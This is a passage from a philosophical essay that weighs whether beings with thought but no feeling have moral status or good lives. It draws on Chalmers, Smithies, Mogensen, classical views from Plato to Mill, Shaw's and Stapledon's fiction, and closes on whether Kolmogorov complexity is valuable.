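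He supports this judgement with an argument about people who feel very little. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who is insensitive to pain, also has little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but plenty of good feelings. He then imagines people whose joys and sorrows are both tiny. If they matter as much as everybody else, it is hard to see how the small step from tiny feelings to none could make a huge moral difference. If they matter much less, then real people with muted feelings also seem to matter less than more emotional people. Chalmers finds that conclusion monstrous too.

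The argument is effective against anyone who thinks that a being matters in proportion to the strength of its feelings. It is less effective against someone who thinks a being must feel something to matter at all. On that view, the last step, from faint feelings to none, is a difference in kind, because a person with faint feelings still cares about something while a Vulcan cares about nothing. Chalmers also needs a sharp boundary, between beings with a little conscious thought and beings with none.

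He extends his judgement to pure thinkers, saying that killing one would be a very serious wrong, comparable to killing an ordinary human. He is tentatively attracted to the view that consciousness of any kind is necessary and sufficient for some degree of moral status, and that conscious thought is necessary and sufficient for full moral status. He admits that neither claim is obvious, and that evidence of conscious thought in other animals might challenge the second. If Prinz is right that all experience is sensory, pure thinkers would not be conscious, so they would have no moral status under these claims.

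### Why Smithies thinks nothing matters to a Vulcan

Smithies agrees that consciousness is necessary for moral status but denies that it is enough. He thinks people often fail to imagine a real Vulcan, a thinker without feelings, because they take away bodily pleasures but leave mental ones. A motorcyclist whose whole body is numb from anaesthetic after a crash can still feel pleased to be alive. Similarly, a scientist who lacks every bodily pleasure but is quietly pleased with a result still feels joy, so she is not a Vulcan.

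He also doubts that the trolley cases show that Vulcans have moral status. It would be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a great painting to save time on the way to work, but neither has moral status. Vulcans, too, might matter only because of their effect on others. Chalmers replies that his judgement stays the same if a Vulcan's death has no consequences for anyone else. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, likewise stipulates that no being with feelings values the Vulcans, and still thinks it wrong to kill them to provide treats for hamsters. Smithies could appeal to the intrinsic value he grants to conscious life, but then he would have to explain why killing a Vulcan seems much more like killing a person than like burning a painting.

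Smithies's main argument begins with the Blob, a creature that drifts on the ocean floor and cannot move itself. It has experiences and simple thoughts, such as "That is red", but it is indifferent to red things and to its own existence. Bringing red objects closer or taking them away would neither benefit nor harm it. Smithies concludes that nothing could make the Blob's life go better or worse for it, so it has no welfare even though it is conscious and thinks.

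To explain this verdict, Smithies uses an idea from the philosopher Peter Railton, now known as the resonance constraint. Under this constraint, what is good for someone must be something they would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware. Otherwise people could be completely alienated from their own good. Smithies turns this into a condition on having welfare at all, and argues as follows.

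1. A being has welfare only if it has desires, or similar attitudes, that give it justifying reasons to act.
2. Such attitudes give it reasons only by disposing it to feel pleasure in what it wants.
3. A Vulcan cannot feel pleasure.
4. So a Vulcan has no welfare. Since only beings with welfare have moral status, it has no moral status either.

The second premise is the controversial one, and Smithies defends it with Radioman, a character invented by the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman has a strong disposition to turn on any radio that is off. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, gets no pleasure from turning radios on, and doesn't think any good will come of it. His disposition explains why he turns on radios but gives him no reason to do so. Smithies infers that being motivated to do something is not the same as wanting to do it.

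On this account, Radioman lacks any pleasure at the thought of a radio playing. Someone who takes a long walk in the sun to buy a beer may get no pleasure from the idea of the walk, but the idea of the beer pleases them, and that gives them a reason to set off. The pleasure need not be selfish. Parents take pleasure in the thought of their children doing well, and they act for the children's sake.

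Quinn thought instead that Radioman lacks the belief that turning on radios is good. Smithies replies that reasons cannot begin with such a belief. If nothing justifies the belief, it cannot justify any action, and if something does, the belief only passes that justification along. Pleasure can end this chain of justification, because people can be pleased by something for no further reason. In an earlier draft, *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies required only that a being feel positively or negatively about things, and left open whether all such feelings are forms of pleasure or displeasure.

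Smithies then argues that no one can explain why Vulcans belong in the moral community but zombies don't. If Vulcans have welfare because they pursue goals, then zombies have it too, since they pursue goals in the same way. If Vulcans have welfare simply because they are conscious, then so does the Blob. Requiring feeling would explain why zombies are excluded, but it would also exclude Vulcans.

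### How good are the replies?

Chalmers thinks that Radioman does want to turn on radios and has some reason to do it, though not a very good one. More importantly, he thinks that a Vulcan is not much like Radioman, since it judges its goals to be important. A similar regress argument would show that mathematical beliefs need support from something other than beliefs. Familiar answers to that problem are that some beliefs may need no further support, may rest on intuition, or may support one another. Mogensen adds that Smithies gives no argument that only feelings can justify beliefs about value, even though perception, intuition and testimony are all plausible alternatives.

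These replies seem right about reasons. If a Vulcan can be justified in believing that understanding the universe is worthwhile, it has a reason to try to understand it. But a being can have a good reason to do something that doesn't benefit it, as a person may when keeping a tedious promise to a stranger. The replies therefore defend the Vulcan's rationality without showing that its life can go well.

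Chalmers is also inclined to reject the resonance constraint. He thinks consciousness can be good for a being that has no attitude towards it, and he suspects a sufficiently rational blob would find its own experience attractive. He is unsure about a blob that only has occasional experiences of brightness, but he says a blob that can consciously think seems to be in the realm of moral status. Smithies's Blob does think, so he and Smithies disagree directly here.

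But the Blob may be easy to dismiss partly because its thoughts are extremely dull. Another of Smithies's examples is dull in the same way. He imagines that an accident will leave him in a permanent coma, and finds that he would not prefer a future with only a monotonous tune in his head to one with no experience at all. A fairer test of unfeeling thought would replace the tune with a century of deep but joyless mathematics. It is less obvious that this would be no better than nothing. Smithies would answer that making the thoughts more sophisticated cannot help a being to which none of them matter. Many people would refuse an operation that removed all their experience and left their behaviour unchanged, but he points out that they would be losing pleasures too, including the pleasure of thinking about philosophy.

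Chalmers's position is least secure on zombies, and he calls his own views about them unsettled. He accepts for the sake of argument that zombies can have desires without feeling. He says such desires are enough to give a conscious creature moral status, but he does not have the same intuition about a zombie. He suggests this is because things can be meaningful only to a conscious being, so a being must be conscious for knowledge or friendship to be valuable for it. Smithies thinks this kind of explanation assumes what it should explain.

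### From Vulcans back to zombies

Luke Roelofs proposes a middle position called motivational sentientism, on which a being has moral status if it has conscious states that motivate it by giving it reasons to act. These states include feelings, and may include conscious judgements that something is valuable. Vulcans would then count, but zombies and the Blob would not. Chalmers finds this view much more tenable than requiring affect, but he worries that it would exclude a pure thinker with no motivation. This worry matters less for a civilisation that keeps choosing problems and trying to solve them, because its members would have plenty of motivation.

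Shepherd asks why the judgements that motivate a Vulcan need to be conscious. He is drawn to the idea that Vulcans matter, and tries several explanations of why they might. One is that their experience is rich enough to be valuable, but a single experience of slight brightness seems to have no value, and it is unclear why many such experiences together should have any. Another is that a Vulcan matters because events that help or hinder its goals show up in its experience, but a zombie also registers whether its plans are succeeding, and it is hard to say what the experience adds.

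The best explanation Shepherd finds for why consciousness might matter morally is that it acquaints a being directly with valuable things. He sees two difficulties with this. First, most philosophers who believe in such acquaintance think it extends only to a person's own experiences, and few of a Vulcan's experiences are obviously valuable. Second, there are other ways of being in touch with what is valuable. If anyone can know that a painting is beautiful or that a sacrifice is noble, Shepherd thinks, a zombie plausibly can too, and it can plan its life around that knowledge. He is very tempted to conclude that zombies also deserve moral consideration, though he thinks one could reasonably require affect, only consciousness, or neither.

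Smithies and Shepherd therefore both find it hard to give a reason for counting Vulcans that does not also apply to zombies. Smithies responds by excluding both, and Shepherd is tempted to include both. Anyone who values unfeeling thought but not unconscious processing has to treat the two cases differently, and so far the main support for doing so is the strong intuition that somebody is there in the Vulcan's case and nobody is in the zombie's.

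Andrew Lee argues in *Speciesism & Sentientism* that this intuition in favour of conscious beings differs from a prejudice in favour of one's own species, because some nonhuman animals clearly have interests and no unconscious thing clearly does. This answers the charge of prejudice in the case of stones and thermostats, but it is less convincing against Shepherd, for whom the dispute is about whether a sophisticated zombie has interests.

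### Respect for beings who cannot benefit

Mogensen rejects the assumption, made in most of the debate so far, that a being without welfare cannot matter for its own sake. He imagines Artemis, perhaps a robot or an alien, who forms sensible judgements about what is worth doing and governs herself by them, but never feels joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain. Like Smithies, he thinks that nothing can be good for someone who has no feelings about anything, so he doubts that Artemis has any welfare, but he argues that she can still be wronged.

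His first argument is that people owe one another respect as well as help. Suppose a vegan's housemate secretly adds meat to her stew because he thinks she needs the protein. He wrongs her even if the meat does her good, and even if her reasons for being vegan have nothing to do with her own welfare. If respect for people's choices does not depend on benefiting them, we may also owe it to a self-governing being that nothing can benefit.

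His second argument concerns killing. Killing a person painlessly against their will is seriously wrong even if the rest of their life would bring them no benefit, and killing a gloomy person seems no less wrong than killing a cheerful one. Mogensen concludes that killing is wrong mainly because of the victim's autonomy. This explains why killing a Vulcan seems about as bad as killing a human, and why a simple sea creature whose whole mental life is one muffled tone seems to matter little or not at all. He leaves open whether an unconscious being could be autonomous in the relevant way, although he finds it plausible that rational belief requires consciousness.

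Richard Yetter Chappell reaches a related position in *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020). He is inclined to think that nothing in a Vulcan's life is good or bad for it in itself, so its welfare is always zero. But he thinks this is comparatively bad for the Vulcan, because it could have had feelings. He also thinks other people would have strong moral reasons to give it some, for the sake of a being who already exists and could look forward to the result. Making a zombie conscious would be more like creating someone new. On Chappell's view, a zombie has no welfare level, not even zero, because nobody is there to have one.

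### What theories of welfare imply

The table shows how four theories of welfare apply to the four versions of the future. On the hybrid theory, something such as knowledge is good for a person only if they enjoy it.

| Theory | (a) Unconscious processing | (b) Unfeeling thought | (c) Joyful thought | (d) The full mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No welfare | Zero, with no pleasure and no pain | Good if the joy of thinking outweighs the frustration | Good if pleasure outweighs pain, with more sources of both |
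| Desire theory | None if desire needs feeling or consciousness, otherwise good if goals succeed | None if desire needs feeling, otherwise good if goals succeed | Good if the thinkers get what they want, and no worse for lacking music they don't want | Good if people get what they want, including art and sensual pleasure |
| Objective list | Perhaps some knowledge, if an unconscious being can have knowledge and benefit from it | Knowledge, but no pleasure and perhaps no love or achievement | Knowledge, achievement and pleasure, but no enjoyment of art | Potentially everything on the list |
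| Hybrid | Nothing, since nobody enjoys anything | Nothing, since nobody enjoys the knowledge | Knowledge counts because the thinkers enjoy it | Knowledge, art and the rest count if people enjoy them |

Whether unfeeling thought can be good for the thinker on desire theories and objective list theories depends on the details of the theory. Mogensen thinks that only desires involving some warmth towards their object matter to welfare. He cites the philosopher Chris Heathwood, who argues that people who do something only because they think they ought to, without any positive feeling, seem to be acting against their own interests. That would be strange if getting what they aim at were enough to benefit them. A Vulcan that devotes its life to science because it judges science important may be in the same position, except that it has no other interests to sacrifice.

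Objective lists also offer unfeeling thinkers fewer goods than they seem to. Pleasure, loving relationships and the appreciation of beauty all seem to involve feeling. Achievement may too, if it takes effort and effort requires a capacity to find things unpleasant. That leaves knowledge as the main good available to such thinkers. According to Smithies, even knowledge isn't always good for the knower, since learning random trivia doesn't benefit a person who isn't curious about it. But deep understanding may differ from trivia, and a defender of the objective list can reject the resonance constraint, as Chalmers is inclined to.

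### Wrong to kill, worth creating?

Even if Chalmers is right that killing a Vulcan is about as bad as killing a human, it does not follow that anyone has a reason to create a world of Vulcans. Moral status restricts what others may do to a being that exists. Similarly, people should keep their promises, but this gives them no reason to make as many promises as they can. The point is especially clear on Mogensen's account, where killing Artemis is wrong because she has a right to run her own life, whether or not her life contains anything good.

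The reverse inference also fails, because a world can be better than an empty one without being good for its inhabitants. Chalmers would not choose to become a Vulcan, but putting Vulcans in an otherwise lifeless galaxy would not deprive anybody of music or joy. Smithies says that a conscious world seems better to him than a zombie world, just as a world full of unconscious life seems better than one of rocks and dust. He can therefore see some value in a civilisation of unfeeling astronomers, more like the value of Moore's unseen mountains than that of a happy life, while denying that anything is good for the astronomers.

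Unfeeling thought has much less to recommend it than joyful thought. If the same astronomers took some delight in their discoveries, they would lose none of their knowledge, and their lives could clearly go well on all four theories. Their lives could also go badly, which is the main argument for leaving feeling out. A civilisation without affect contains no agony, grief or despair, however long it lasts. Chalmers expects this to influence engineers, who may deliberately build artificial minds without affect to avoid harming them if they believe that only affect confers moral status. Those minds could not suffer, but if he is right about Vulcans, it would still be wrong to use them as tools or kill them for convenience.

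## Is a life of pure thought the best life or a poor one?

Philosophers have long compared lives of thought with and without pleasure. Several ranked thinking above every other human activity, but they usually meant a particular kind of thinking, and most assumed that the thinker would enjoy it. Their views may therefore support a thought-only future less than that ranking suggests.

### Plato's test of unmixed lives

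In Plato's *Philebus* (translated by Harold Fowler, 1925), Socrates and a younger man, Protarchus, discuss whether the good is pleasure or wisdom. They agree that the good must be perfect, that anyone who has it must need nothing more, and that every intelligent being must pursue it. Socrates then proposes imagining a life of pleasure without wisdom and a life of wisdom without pleasure. If either life needs anything more, the pleasure or wisdom in it is not the good.

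Protarchus says he would gladly spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Socrates replies that without mind, memory or true opinion, he could not know that he was enjoying himself, remember past pleasures or anticipate future ones. Socrates says this would be the life of an oyster, which leaves Protarchus speechless.

The other life has complete knowledge and perfect memory of everything, but no pleasure or pain at all. This is the most successful form that thought without feeling could take. Protarchus rejects it at once and thinks everyone would prefer a life that combines pleasure and wisdom. Near the end of the dialogue, Socrates asks whether anyone would rather have wisdom without the slightest pleasure than wisdom with some. Protarchus answers that it is useless to keep asking the same question.

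If adding pleasure would improve a life of pure thought, that life is not perfect, but it may still be very good. A friendship of thirty years is good even though forty would have been better. So this test counts against the claim that thought is the only good, but it does not show whether a life of knowing everything and feeling no joy would be excellent or worthless.

Protarchus is also quick to reject the life of wisdom. Sommerville (2019), in *Attitudinal Pleasure in Plato's Philebus*, points out that Socrates offers no thought experiment to match the oyster. Protarchus only reports what he would want, and he already enjoys things. His refusal is therefore much like Chalmers's refusal to become a Vulcan, which Chalmers does not treat as evidence that Vulcans don't matter.

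The life that Socrates and Protarchus judge best contains more than thought and the joy of thinking. Socrates includes what he calls pure pleasures, which involve no pain, such as the pleasures of learning and of certain colours, shapes and sounds. They also include the practical arts, because they agree that a man who understood only the divine circle and sphere would be unable to find his way home. When Socrates asks about music, which he thinks relies on guesswork, Protarchus says they must include it if their life is to be a life at all. But they never test a life of wisdom and the joy of learning without music or the senses, which is the life that an admirer of joyful thought needs to defend.

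### Could a human life be better than a god's?

Philebus objects that Socrates's favourite has failed the test too. Socrates accepts this about his own mind but not about "the true mind, which is also divine". He and Protarchus later agree that a life of thought without joy or sorrow may be the most godlike life, because such feelings would not be fitting for gods. Fletcher (2014), in *Plato on Pure Pleasure and the Best Life*, describes the resulting puzzle. If the mixed life is better than the unmixed one, and the unmixed life is the most divine, then the best human life is better than the life of a god.

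Matthew Evans, whose reading Sommerville discusses, concludes that the god's life of unfeeling thought is better and that Protarchus rejects it only because no human being could live it. If Evans is right, minds that could live such a life would have the best life there is, and human reluctance to choose it would reflect only human limits.

Sommerville objects that Socrates sets out to say what is good for all who can share in reason, which includes gods. Vogt, in *Rethinking the Contest Between Pleasure and Wisdom*, takes the same phrase to cover only human beings. She notes that near the end of the dialogue Socrates distinguishes the good for human beings from the good in the universe and from the good itself. If she is right, Protarchus's choice could settle what is good for him but leave open what would be good for an alien or what would make a world good. But Protarchus himself says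 that neither unmixed life is desirable "for man or any other living being", which is hard to read as a claim about people alone.

Another solution to the puzzle is that the gods do feel some pleasure. Gabriela Carone argues that Socrates denies them only the pleasures of filling a lack, such as drinking when thirsty. Fletcher goes further and argues that certain pure pleasures are good in themselves and worthy of gods. On this reading, even a perfect mind is better off with some pleasure, and Socrates ends up rejecting the idea that the unmixed life of thought is the most divine.

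Sommerville proposes that this pleasure is an attitude, not a feeling. Drawing on the philosopher Fred Feldman, he says that a person under anaesthetic could be pleased that a war had ended while feeling nothing. A god without a body could be pleased about the Trojan War in the same way. Its life would still mix thought and pleasure, because being pleased about something is a kind of thinking.

This would appeal to anyone who wants unfeeling thinkers to have good lives, but it may not help them. Sommerville suggests that to be pleased by something is to welcome it, to wish it would continue, or to act to stop it from ending. If welcoming a proof feels good, then the thinker has affect and the future is one of joyful thought. If it doesn't, then being pleased may be no more than a tendency to keep something going, and Radioman has that tendency towards radios. People easily think of Feldman's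 patient as well off because they imagine some gladness that the anaesthetic has not numbed.

### Aristotle's case for contemplation

In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that complete happiness consists in contemplation, and so that thinking makes for the best life. Joachim Aufderheide's commentary, *Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics Book X*, distinguishes six reasons he gives, which are roughly as follows.

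1. Happiness is activity in accordance with virtue, so the greatest happiness is the activity of the best part of us. That part is the understanding, and the things it contemplates are the best things anyone can know.
2. People can contemplate more continuously than they can do anything else.
3. Contemplation is the most pleasant of the virtuous activities.
4. It is the most self-sufficient. A just person needs other people to treat justly, but a wise person can contemplate alone, though perhaps better with fellow workers.
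5. People love it for its own sake, because nothing comes of it except the contemplating.
6. It belongs to leisure. Soldiers and politicians work for something beyond their work, such as peace or power.

Aristotle's third reason is that contemplation is pleasant, so his argument supports a future of joyful thought. He says that a happy life has pleasure mixed into it and that philosophy offers pleasures of wonderful purity and stability. He adds that contemplation has its own pleasure, which strengthens the activity, and says elsewhere that God always enjoys a single, simple pleasure. Someone who used only the other five reasons to defend thought without pleasure would be defending a life that he never describes.

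Contemplation in Aristotle's sense also differs from research. He expects people who have attained knowledge to spend their time more pleasantly than people who are still looking for it, and a civilisation that spends centuries on unsolved conjectures is mostly still looking. Many mathematicians would say that the search is the best part. They may be right, but Aristotle's account doesn't support that view.

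Some of the remaining reasons are weak grounds for preferring thought to art. People also love listening to a string quartet for its own sake. In the *Politics*, Aristotle himself gives music a place in education because it is a good way to spend leisure. Things of little value, such as sleep, can also be self-sufficient and continuous. These qualities matter more over a million years, when a good activity is easier to sustain if it needs few supplies and never has to stop, but we can't infer from them that the activity is good.

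That leaves the first reason, that the understanding is the best thing in us. Aristotle supports it by considering the gods. Everyone supposes that they are alive and supremely happy, so they must be doing something. In another translation, he says the circumstances of moral action would be "trivial and unworthy of gods", yet the gods can hardly be asleep. If they neither act nor make anything, he asks, what is left but contemplation? He concludes that human beings are happiest when they do what most resembles this.

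Aristotle's argument works by elimination, so it fails if his list of activities is incomplete. A god that listened to music or watched the sea would be neither acting nor producing. A defender could answer that listening and watching are forms of contemplation, since the Greek word for it, *theoria*, also meant watching a festival or a spectacle. But if contemplation includes enjoying a spectacle, his argument no longer favours thought over art.

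Aristotle also says that the understanding is what each person most truly is, and that what is proper to a thing by nature is best and most pleasant for it. The first claim is doubtful for human beings, who seem to be their bodies and feelings at least as much as their intellects. It is more convincing for a pure thinker, which has no body or feelings to neglect. By the same reasoning, though, a species whose nature was to sing would do best to sing. Aristotle would reply that understanding is divine and singing is not, but then his conclusion depends on understanding being superior, no longer on what is proper to each creature.

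### Aquinas on happiness without a body

Thomas Aquinas adopted much of Aristotle's account in the thirteenth century and asked whether a thinker needs a body to be happy. His *Summa Theologiae* distinguishes the imperfect happiness people can have in this life from perfect happiness, which consists in seeing God's essence. Imperfect happiness depends on the body, because in this life the intellect cannot work without mental images. No image could show God's essence, so perfect happiness does not depend on the body, and the souls of the saints can have it before they get their bodies back.

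He thinks delight accompanies the happiness of this vision as heat accompanies fire, because the will comes to rest in the good it has reached. But he ranks the vision above the delight. The will rests in an activity because that activity is good, he argues, so the activity cannot be good merely because the will rests in it. If the joy of understanding is likewise a response to something good about understanding, then a future of joyful thinkers contains something good besides their joy. Sidgwick could answer that people seek some activities only because they are pleasant, and that research may be one of them.

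Aquinas still holds that the body contributes to the well-being of happiness, though not to its essence. A soul without its body is satisfied with what it has, but wishes the body could share in it. When the body returns, happiness grows in extent but not in intensity. Budziszewski (2020), in *Question 4, Article 6*, explains that the body contributes to the well-being of the whole person. Trabbic (2011), in *The Human Body and Human Happiness in Aquinas's Summa Theologiae*, argues that this account has problems, given how strongly Aquinas insists elsewhere that a human being is a unity of body and soul.

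According to Aquinas, even the lowest angel already has all the happiness it will ever have, whereas separated souls do not. Even someone who does not believe in angels can use this distinction. A human being who gave up their body to become a pure thinker would be like a separated soul and might always be missing something, while a mind that never had a body would be more like an angel. If the thinkers of the far future were never embodied, it is a mistake to picture them as having lost something.

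But seeing God satisfies Aquinas's saints completely because God is the highest good. The thinkers would have no equivalent, since no theorem about prime numbers is the highest good. Aquinas therefore offers a reason to think that lacking a body is no great obstacle to happiness, but hardly any reason to think that intricate thought would supply it.

### The Buddhist formless attainments

Early Buddhist texts also rank some states without sensual pleasure very highly. They describe four absorptions, called *jhanas*, that a meditator reaches after withdrawing from sensual pleasure. The first brings rapture and still includes deliberate thought. The thinking stops in the second, the rapture fades in the third, and the fourth has neither pleasure nor pain. Four formless attainments follow, in which the meditator is absorbed in infinite space, then infinite consciousness, then nothingness, and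 finally a state that is neither perception nor its absence. Beings reborn in the corresponding realms have no bodies and live for tens of thousands of aeons.

In the *Bahuvedaniya Sutta*, the Buddha calls each of these states a finer happiness than the one before it. He expects people to object that happiness requires pleasant feeling, and answers that he does not use the word only for pleasant feelings. Elsewhere, when his disciple Sariputta is asked how nirvana can be happiness if nothing is felt there, he replies that it is happiness because nothing is felt. Both answers rest on the idea that feelings, even pleasant ones, disturb the mind, and that each successive state removes a disturbance.

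Sariputta's answer conflicts with Smithies's claim that nothing can be good for a being that feels nothing. A fondness for puzzles can't explain his answer, because the meditator gives up deliberate thought long before reaching the formless states. For the same reason, it lends little support to a civilisation of theorists, whose restless curiosity would itself be a long disturbance from this point of view. The Buddha also didn't regard the formless states as the final goal. He learned two of them from his teachers and then left, because they led only to rebirth in the formless realms and not to the end of suffering.

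The meditator also chose this path after knowing the pleasures of the senses, and is escaping craving and pain. The peace of the formless states may be valuable chiefly as a release from these, in which case a mind that had never felt either would gain little from it.

### Mill's competent judges

These thinkers all relied on claims about which life is better, and John Stuart Mill proposed a way to check such claims. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he says that one pleasure is more desirable than another if almost everyone who has experienced both clearly prefers it, regardless of any sense of moral duty. It is higher in quality if they would not give it up for any amount of the other, even knowing that it brings more discontent. Mill thought that people who have experienced both pleasures that use their higher faculties and pleasures that don't prefer the former. He concluded that it is better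 to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side of the question.

One objection is that the judges are biased. Nobody can fully appreciate advanced mathematics without years of study, and few people study it for years unless they already like it, so most people who prefer something else drop out before they are competent to judge. Mill makes this worse by discounting the choice of people who abandon intellectual pleasures for sensual ones, because he thinks they have usually lost the capacity for the higher pleasures. If all of these people are excluded, the only judges left are those who still prefer intellectual pleasures.

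The best reply is that a person has to have enjoyed mathematics to know what its pleasure is like, so liking it is not in itself a bias. The bias comes from how the judges are selected, and better selection can reduce it. One could ask people who love both mathematics and music, such as mathematicians who are also devoted violinists, and count people who gave up mathematics for music as well as those who did the reverse. Critics who love music need the same check as number theory enthusiasts. Surveys of which life people prefer can help only if the respondents know both.

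Even with an ideal panel, Mill's test could rank thought highest without showing that thought alone is enough. Suppose most of the mathematicians would give up the violin before mathematics. That would mean they rank mathematics higher, but nearly all of them would still prefer to keep both. The test compares only pleasures, so it can't assess thought without feeling. And Mill's higher pleasures include those of feeling and imagination as well as intellect, so poetry would count among them.

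Mill had personal reasons for including them. His *Autobiography* (1873) describes an almost entirely intellectual education. At twenty he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he worked for came about, realised that he would not, and fell into a long depression. He came to believe that constant analysis had worn away his feelings. Music gave him some relief, although he worried that composers would eventually run out of combinations of notes, and in 1828 he found more lasting help in Wordsworth's poems. Few people have come closer than Mill to a life of thought alone, and he found it unbearable, though he is only one case and depression has many causes.

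### Shaw's Ancients

George Bernard Shaw imagined judges who had tried both lives and chose the opposite of what Mill needed. The last part of his play *Back to Methuselah* (1921) is set in the year 31,920, when people hatch from eggs looking about seventeen. They spend four years dancing, making sculpture and falling in love. Then they lose interest in these things and become Ancients, who wander alone in thought for centuries until an accident kills them. One girl who is nearly four upsets her boyfriend by telling him that the properties of numbers are more interesting than dancing.

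The young assume that the Ancients must be miserable, but an Ancient replies that one moment of the ecstasy of his life would strike them dead. Unlike Vulcans, then, the Ancients find joy in thinking. They regard their bodies as the last of their toys and look forward to a day when "there will be no people, only thought". They once enjoyed art and love and now prefer thinking, so they seem to satisfy Mill's requirement fully.

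But one Ancient admits that when something no longer interests them, they no longer know it. The Ancients remember having danced, but they may not remember what was good about it. Mill would have disqualified any judge who had lost the capacity for one of the pleasures being compared, and that rule must also apply to the Ancients, who have lost the pleasures of dancing and sculpture.

The change also happens to everyone at about the same age, whatever they have thought or read, much as puberty does. Suppose a species developed the other way round, so that its young were fascinated by numbers until they were four, then found proofs tedious and spent the next thousand years dancing. Few people would conclude from this that dancing was better than mathematics. A later taste is evidence of greater insight only if people acquired it by understanding something they had missed before.

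Shaw's characters give reasons for the change, and these deserve more weight than the change itself. The girl complains that nobody could spend centuries on a few tunes and a few notes. That is a fair objection to music made by four-year-olds, but the play contains no composer with three hundred years of practice. Martellus, a sculptor, smashed his busts because a statue only imitates life. His complaint applies to portraits but not to fugues, which don't imitate anything. It would also apply to theories, since a theory of a star is no more a star than a bust is a person. An Ancient says that art is a mirror in which people see their souls, and that those who have a direct sense of life don't need mirrors. This is the most interesting reason, but it assumes that art is useful only for self-knowledge, and a person who knows herself perfectly well can still want to hear a song.

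The Ancients want to become pure thought because they want to live for ever and bodies eventually break. If their bodies were indestructible, they would lose this reason for leaving them. Wanting to live for ever is no reason to think that a bodiless life would be better while it lasted.

### What Stapledon's Great Brains discovered

The Great Brains of Stapledon's novel begin with thought and come to believe that they have missed almost everything else. In *Man Remakes Himself*, the first successful one fills a concrete turret forty feet across. He is immensely curious but has no fear, anger, sexual desire or tenderness, and he values his most devoted servants only as a means to his research. After three thousand years he creates some ten thousand others like himself, because he needs colleagues of his own ability for his research.

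The Brains' research goes well for another three thousand years, and they seem content. Then progress slows. An ordinary person who is stuck can turn to friends, exercise or art, but these mean nothing to the Brains. They grow coldly jealous of the servants they watch playing and making love. They exterminate nearly all natural human beings, kill every animal they have no use for, and spend thousands of years experimenting on captives, hoping to improve their own minds.

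The experiments fail, but the Brains unexpectedly learn from them to separate their captives' passing cravings from what the captives most deeply value. They find that the captives value one another, love, art and the activity of their bodies as clearly and firmly as the Brains value knowledge. The Brains conclude that their own worst defect is limited insight into values, caused by too little body and too little of the lower brain, not by a lack of intellect. They can't repair themselves, so they design a new human species with a complete body, a full range of emotions and a natural gift for art and love.

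Stated as an argument, their reasoning is roughly this.

1. The Brains treat their own clear conviction that knowledge is valuable as good evidence that it is.
2. The captives have an equally clear conviction that love, art and bodily activity are valuable.
3. So the Brains have equally good evidence that these things are valuable too.
4. The Brains cannot appreciate them, because they lack the bodies and the feelings that this requires.
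5. So the Brains are blind to real goods, and their civilisation is poorer for it.

The comparison in the first three steps is a strong challenge to someone who dismisses love of music as a quirk of human biology but trusts their own love of mathematics, because they must find a relevant difference between the two convictions. But a sceptic may answer that both convictions are only attitudes, produced by different kinds of brain, and that neither is evidence of anything. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that the Brains are missing something valuable, like people who cannot see, rather than just lacking a taste, like people who don't care for liquorice.

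Stapledon compares the Brains' achievement to a blind race inventing organs of sight after studying physics. Blind people can check that sight is real by having a sighted friend describe an object across the room, then walking over and touching it. The argument would be much stronger if minds with affection and art could offer a similar check, for instance by solving problems that had defeated the Brains, in ways the Brains could verify. In the novel, the new species goes on to deal with matters that earlier humans had never suspected. But this happens because the author decided it would, and outside the novel nobody has shown that a love of music is necessary for understanding the cosmos. Even if someone did, it would prove only that art is useful for gaining knowledge.

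This is how the Brains think of it. They still say that it is their nature to care most for knowing, and they create their successors to attain perfect knowledge through them. They accept in theory that love and art have value of their own, but they cannot be moved by it. They later fail to understand the people they have made, try to rule them, and die in the war that follows. The Brains learn that art is valuable by studying people who value it, so the novel suggests that a mind can know this without a body, even though the Brains cannot appreciate art themselves.

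The argument also has to show that the Brains lack insight because they lack bodies. They have eyes on stalks, a chemical sense that can identify almost any compound by its flavour, and fingers that are sensitive to warmth. They feel delight, frustration and jealousy, but they lack affection for each other or anyone else. A civilisation of bodiless thinkers who loved one another might have most of the insight that the Brains are missing, and nothing in the story rules this out. To isolate the effect of the body, one would have to compare such thinkers with others who were just as affectionate but could also dance and taste.

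A fair test of the Brains' way of life would also have to leave out their cruelty and the failure of their research. Suppose they had evolved alone on an empty planet, never harmed anyone, and kept making discoveries forever. They would never have become frustrated or suspected that they were missing anything. If their lives were still poor, it could only be because love and art are important goods whether or not those who lack them notice.

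Even if the peaceful Brains miss some goods, that is not enough to make their lives poor. Bats may enjoy echolocation in a way that no human can share, but people do not usually think this makes human life poor. A critic of the Brains has to show that music, touch and affection matter far more than whatever humans miss by not being bats.

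## Is complexity good in itself?

The complexity of the Great Brains' thinking could make up for whatever they are missing only if complexity is valuable. That claim is easy to confuse with the claim that human values are complex, meaning that a full description of them would be very long. Neither claim implies the other. A complete list of what one person cares about might run to a thousand pages and include silence, plain bread and an empty beach, none of which is complex. And if complexity were the only good thing, human values would be simple, because "make everything as complex as possible" is a short instruction.

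Anyone who admires a future of complex thought for its complexity must assume that complexity is valuable. Mathematicians and physicists have defined complexity in several exact ways, so we can check whether any of them describes something worth having.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define the Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits as the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then stops. In symbols,

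K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

where x is the string, p is a program and U is a general-purpose computer. The choice of programming language makes only a limited difference. Anyone can convert a program from one language to another by adding a translator, and the translator has the same length whatever the string.

Consider three strings, each a million bits long.

- A million zeros. The program says "print 0 a million times". It needs a short instruction plus the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write.
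- The first million bits of pi. The digits look patternless, but a short program can calculate them. Again it needs only a fixed set of instructions plus about 20 bits to say when to stop.
- A million coin tosses. There is almost certainly no pattern to exploit, so the program has to contain the whole string and is about a million bits long.

Nearly all strings are like the coin tosses, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Among strings a million bits long, fewer than one in a million have a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string.

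Noise therefore has the highest Kolmogorov complexity, and a galaxy full of static would be more complex than one full of libraries. Mathematics scores especially low, because a short program can start from a few axioms and print everything that follows from them, up to any chosen length of proof. The full list is hardly more complex than a row of zeros.

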